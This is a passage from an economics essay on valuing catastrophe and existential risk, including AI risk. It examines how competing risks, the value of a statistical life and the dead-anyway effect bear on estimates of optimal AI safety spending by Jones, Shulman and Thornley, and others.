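Martin and Pindyck generally assume that η is above 1, as most work in finance and macroeconomics does. In *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes* (2017), they applied their full model, with η = 2, to rough estimates for seven catastrophes, including a pandemic and earthquakes. Society would pay 15.9 percent of consumption to avert the pandemic if the other six remained, and 12.5 percent if the other six are left out. Averting all seven is worth 33.9 percent, less than the 46 percent the separate amounts add up to, because each payment leaves society poorer when it considers the next.

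These figures treat the pandemic as a loss of consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) instead model a pandemic that kills part of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged, alongside a separate catastrophe that only destroys consumption. They found that each threat raises willingness to pay to avert the other. In their 2017 example, a virus strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 5 percent of people, and a nuclear terrorist attack comes every 25 years on average and cuts consumption by about 5.5 percent. With η = 2, the nuclear threat raises willingness to pay to avert the virus from 24.1 to 26.5 percent of consumption, and the virus raises willingness to pay to avert the nuclear attack from 12.5 to 15.3 percent.

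The second increase depends on how the model values money after death. Martin and Pindyck set VSL at seven times lifetime consumption at every level of wealth and infer the utility of the dead from that. When η is 2, this makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much in death as in life, although they had started from the usual assumption that it is worth less. A loss of consumption therefore does more harm when more people die. If consumption were worth nothing to the dead, the same figures would give a willingness to pay of 11.9 percent to avert the nuclear attack, slightly less than if there were no virus.

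The model also does not contradict Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, because only one of its catastrophes kills people. Replacing the nuclear attack with a second, identical virus lowers willingness to pay to avert the first virus from 24.1 to 18.1 percent. In this model, saving people's lives is worth more when a second catastrophe would impoverish them and less when it would kill them.

### Risks that return

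A competing risk may also come later and shorten the life that someone has paid to save. In *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, a new cancer diagnosis lowers VSL because the patient expects a shorter life, but also raises it because she starts to spend her wealth faster. Which effect is larger depends partly on how prudent she is.

For humanity as a whole, the later risks are those of future centuries. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad examined them with what he calls the Simple Model, which he took from Toby Ord. Every century has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction, r (here a level of risk, not a reduction), and nothing of value follows extinction. Counted in centuries, the expected value of the future is

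(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century the future is worth four centuries, and at 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

Surviving this century secures the century itself and the chance of later ones, which together are worth 1 + (1 − r)/r = 1/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f removes fr of risk, so the cut is worth fr × 1/r = f, which does not depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1, because the cut is ten times as large at the higher level but the future it protects is worth a tenth as much. A cut of fixed absolute size d is worth d/r, which falls as risk rises. Going from 20 to 19 percent is worth a twentieth of a century, and going from 2 to 1 percent is worth half of one. The model does not include money, so it has no dead-anyway effect to offset the way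 danger in later centuries lowers the value of surviving this one.

Even if later centuries are more valuable, the case for reducing risk remains weak when the risk is high. Thorstad finds that if a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries survived, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f/r times the value of the present century, where r is the risk per century. Cutting the risk by a tenth is then worth half the value of the present century at a risk of 20 percent and 50 times that value at 0.2 percent.

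The result changes if the danger is temporary. Many people who think the risk is high also believe that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will drop to a low level. Suppose it is 20 percent per century now and will eventually fall to 0.1 percent. The value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent depends on how long the danger lasts:

| Length of the dangerous period | Value of the cut, in centuries |
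|---|---|
| 1 century | 20 |
| 5 centuries | 8.3 |
| 20 centuries | 0.4 |
| Permanent | 0.1 |

If only the present century is dangerous, its level of risk doesn't affect the value of the future after it. Removing a percentage point of risk is worth ten centuries at any starting level, and a proportional cut is worth more when the risk is higher. If five centuries are dangerous, the later ones add competing risks, so removing a point is worth 4.1 centuries when the risk is 20 percent in each century and 9.3 when it is 2 percent. Thorstad thinks a temporary period of high risk, or "time of perils", is the best way to reconcile high estimates of current risk with an enormous value for reducing it, but he argues that the evidence for one is weak.

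## What does this imply for spending on AI safety?

### Two calculations that count present lives

An AI catastrophe could kill people alive now, so the case for reducing that risk doesn't have to depend on the value of future generations. Two calculations price the danger to people alive now using the value of a statistical life (VSL) that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

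Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent mortality risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

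In Jones's model, a representative person divides income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V

where V is the utility of the rest of life and β, the discount factor, is the weight the person gives it today. At the best level of spending,

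u'(c) = −δ'(x) β V

so the last dollar costs as much utility now as it is expected to save later.

In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values, drawing the starting risk from between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, mostly those with a low risk and ineffective spending. None of these figures includes benefits to future generations. The abstract of Jones's published chapter keeps the main numbers but extends the period of danger from a decade to "a decade or two". In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026)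 reports the same average and Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

The spending figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It cuts the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The two amounts differ because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption and spending as a share of a ten-year period, without converting between them. Converting them has the same effect in his equation as dividing the risk by ten. At a risk of 1 percent, the first dollar spent then buys only 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. Jones's figure of 15.8 percent of GDP then applies to a risk of 10 percent instead of 1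 percent, and his figure of 8.3 percent applies to a risk of 5 percent instead of 0.5 percent. The average across his simulations would fall too. Large spending is still justified if one accepts the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They take Toby Ord's estimates of these risks over the next century (5, 3 and 10 percent, respectively) and treat them as independent, which gives a combined risk of 17 percent, or about 1.85 percent per decade. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade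 is about 1 percent.

They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion if discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive. With the values they consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

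The $646 billion is calculated from the assumed size of the risk reduction, not from the 17 percent, so it does not depend on the assumption that the threats are independent. Correlation between the threats could still affect how much the package reduces the risk. The result also provides little information about AI in particular, because Shulman and Thornley allot at most $10 billion of the cost to AI safety and governance. Under their assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

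### A risk that everyone shares

Applying Pratt and Zeckhauser's theory to these calculations takes several inferences from the formulas, none of which are claims by Jones or by Shulman and Thornley.

A catastrophe that threatens everyone equally is a dispersed risk in Pratt and Zeckhauser's sense. Their model counts each person's own probability of death and ignores whether the deaths coincide. A 1 percent chance that all 8 billion people die together is therefore valued the same as 8 billion separate risks of 1 percent. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, confirms that correlation between people's deaths leaves VSL unchanged in the standard model. Correlation would raise VSL if people valued their own survival less when others had died, because those who survive a shared risk survive together. However, Hammitt cites a review of 19 studies in which people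 almost always preferred the more catastrophic of two risks, which suggests that they would pay less to avoid it.

In Pratt and Zeckhauser's examples, a dispersed risk is small for each person, but a risk of extinction can be large for everyone. If the chance of extinction is 50 percent, each person faces a 50 percent risk of dying from it.

Extinction also leaves no heirs, so the dead-anyway effect reaches its upper limit and multiplies VSL by 1/(1 − p). This multiplier is 1.01 at a risk of 1 percent, 1.11 at 10 percent and 2 at 50 percent. With surviving heirs, as in the logarithmic example, it would be 1.67 at 50 percent. With no family left to provide for, the constrained-bequest effect cannot reverse the increase in VSL. At the risk of about 1 percent in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, the dead-anyway effect would add less than $7 billion to their $646 billion.

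Losing heirs also widens the gap between living and dying, u − v, and for anyone with children this effect probably matters more. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) makes a related point about how people discount the future. A purely selfish person treats her own death and human extinction alike, but someone who cares about her descendants can take comfort in their survival only if humanity survives. In Jones's model, counting one future generation the size of the present one, with lives worth twice as much, raises his baseline for spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

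When everyone faces the same risk, Pratt and Zeckhauser's correction for public spending has nothing to equalize. The multipliers below show this for people with equal wealth and no heirs, when some face a 50 percent risk and the rest face none:

| Share of people at a 50% risk | VSL multiplier for them, uncorrected | VSL multiplier, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2 | 1.05 |
| Half | 2 | 1.33 |
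| Everyone | 2 | 2 |

If an AI-designed pathogen threatened a single region, a government would be wrong to pay twice the usual amount per life saved there, because most of the people paying would survive and still have a use for the money. Paying twice the usual amount would be right if the pathogen threatened everyone equally.

Insurance cannot remove the effect either. Extinction would leave no insurer to pay a claim and nobody to receive it. Annuities don't help because the extra money they pay survivors comes from buyers who have died, and extinction would kill either all of the buyers or none of them.

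### When people pay

These multipliers apply only if people would have spent the money after the danger had passed. In Jones's model they give up consumption beforehand, while they are certainly alive. Giving up a dollar lowers their utility by u'(c), which isn't multiplied by the probability of survival, so the dead-anyway effect disappears at every level of risk.

Competing risks remain, and nothing offsets them. Jones notes that they would enter through β and would matter little if they were small. His approximation for optimal spending shows how they work:

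share of GDP ≈ φ δ₀ β V / u'(y) − 1/(ξT)

Here φ is the share of the risk that money can remove, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, y is income (set at 1), ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the length of the period in years. At a risk of 0.5 percent, the first term is 30 percent of GDP and the second is 20 percent, so people should spend about 10 percent of GDP. An independent 10 percent chance of dying from something else reduces the first term to 27 percent and spending to 7 percent. Spending falls by almost a third when the benefit falls by a tenth, because the second term, for effectiveness, stays the same. The full equation gives a smaller drop in spending, from 8.3 to about 7.2 percent. With the conversion to ten-year units, all these figures apply to an AI risk of 5 percent.

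In Jones's model, raising only the part of AI risk that money cannot remove leaves optimal spending unchanged. This is because Jones adds that part to the removable part, which makes the two mutually exclusive, like bullets in different chambers of a revolver.

Growiec and Prettner argue that acknowledging a higher extinction risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. In Jones's model, optimal spending instead rises from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of GDP when the risk doubles to 2 percent. The results differ because they concern different risks. Spending can reduce the risk in Jones's model, so it can remove more when the starting risk is higher. A danger that will persist whatever people spend is a competing risk, which weakens the incentive to spend. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for interventions that people believe will lower the risk.

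The dead-anyway effect can return if safety spending displaces investment instead of consumption. If the world pays for safety research by building fewer factories, the loss comes later and only survivors bear it, so the multiplier applies to that part of the cost. A single country can also delay the cost by borrowing, and Hammitt points out that governments can do this when fighting a pandemic. Humanity as a whole can't, because it has no one else to borrow from.

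An AI company faces a similar choice when it needs computing power for safety work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking it from customers, who lose services now, with taking it from research on more capable models, which delays the services those models would provide. Taking it from customers sacrifices fewer services if finishing the research would free a lot of computing power for their use. Otherwise, taking it from capability research sacrifices fewer. Gan caps the services that customers may lose and then minimizes the risk, so the comparison doesn't require putting a value on a life. The dead-anyway effect would still give a planner a reason to prefer taking from capability research, because losses that come after the danger matter only if people survive it. If the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, as in one of Gan's scenarios,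 there is only a 25 percent chance that anyone will be alive to bear those losses.

### Pricing large cuts in risk

Both calculations use a VSL estimated from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. Hammitt asks what happens when the reduction in risk is much larger. His example is a person with $60,000 in wealth, a 99 percent chance of surviving the year and a VSL of $10 million. He assumes that her VSL falls in proportion to her wealth as she spends, and that money is worth nothing to her after death.

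| Cut in the risk of death | Most she would pay | Payment per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $9.9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $9.2 million |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $4.9 million |

Multiplying $10 million by 1 percent therefore gives about twice what this person would pay, and more than she owns. The same objection applies to Jones's $100,000, but less to his full model, in which each extra dollar is harder to give up and payments are spread over a decade. It barely affects Shulman and Thornley's argument, because their package lowers each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, and for a cut of that size Hammitt's formula gives a rate less than 5 percent below VSL.

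Hammitt doubts that a household with $60,000 would give up $48,600. One explanation he considers is that people will spend only a limited share of their income on safety, however large the benefit. If VSL fell much faster as people spent, with an elasticity of 10 instead of 1, the household would pay $15,900.

People's limited wealth also limits the dead-anyway effect. When Hammitt lowers the starting chance of survival from 99 to 50 percent, the amount a person would pay to cut her risk of death by 1 in 10,000 nearly doubles, to $1,950. The amount she would pay to cut it by 1 in 100 rises by only 19 percent, to $57,700, because she has almost no money left to give. A multiplier of two at a 50 percent risk is therefore a guide to the value of small improvements, but it would greatly overstate what people could pay for a programme that removed most of the danger.

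### Objections to the calculations

Judith Chevalier, who discussed Jones's paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), questions whether society values avoiding extinction at the sum of everyone's VSL. In Chevalier (2025), *Existential AI risk*, she estimates that about $3 billion of US spending on deflecting asteroids lowered the chance of Americans being wiped out over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

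This is evidence about what governments do, which may differ from what their citizens would pay for. Chevalier mentions a survey in which only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should not undertake asteroid defence, and she suggests the public may struggle to judge whether spending matches such small probabilities. Her estimate also depends on a guess that the programme halved the risk. Still, the value placed on a life matters a great deal. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which estimates the economic damage from AI systems escaping human control, uses $50,000 per life, a figure from Richard Posner's 2004 book on catastrophes that is one two-hundredth of Jones's. At that value, the optimal spending in Jones's model would be zero.

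Chevalier also objects that a country cannot keep the benefits of preventing extinction for itself. Other countries may leave the cost to whoever pays first, or develop AI faster while a more cautious country slows down. The first problem is less serious than it sounds for the United States, because Shulman and Thornley's package is worth its cost even when they count only American lives. But it does mean that countries acting alone will neglect projects worth funding jointly. For example, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States but worthwhile for a coalition. The second problem is harder, because a rival's faster development could cancel the reduction in risk.

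In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions the risk probabilities, listing biases that could distort surveys of AI researchers, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions. Such biases matter more once the units in Jones's model are consistent, because a 1 percent risk then no longer justifies spending in the baseline, but a 5 percent risk does.

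Lashkari also asks whether people's dislike of unknown probabilities should change the answer. Hammitt describes work by Nicolas Treich showing that this dislike raises VSL in much the same way as the dead-anyway effect, by giving more weight to the higher estimates of the risk. The increase is usually modest, and it occurs only if people know how much the spending will reduce the risk. For AI safety research, the size of that reduction is at least as uncertain as the risk itself.

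Another objection is that safety spending may achieve little. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the paper at an NBER conference, argues that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that AI is too valuable for this to happen. If he is right, the effectiveness of safety spending is close to zero and optimal spending in Jones's model is zero, as it was in a third of the simulations. In Gan's model, by contrast, moving computing power from customers to safety research, and doing more of the work early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another, without delaying any advance in capability. But Gan built these scenarios from judgements about risk and about how fast safety research makes progress, so the results depend on the assumption that safety research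 works and cannot establish it.

Neither spending calculation includes the years of life that people could lose if AI is slowed down. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die of something, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths, so he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This argument about competing risks is different from the dead-anyway effect, which concerns the money people would leave unspent if they died. Bostrom's argument counts against safety measures that cause long delays, but it strengthens the case for other safety measures, because the people they save could live much longer.
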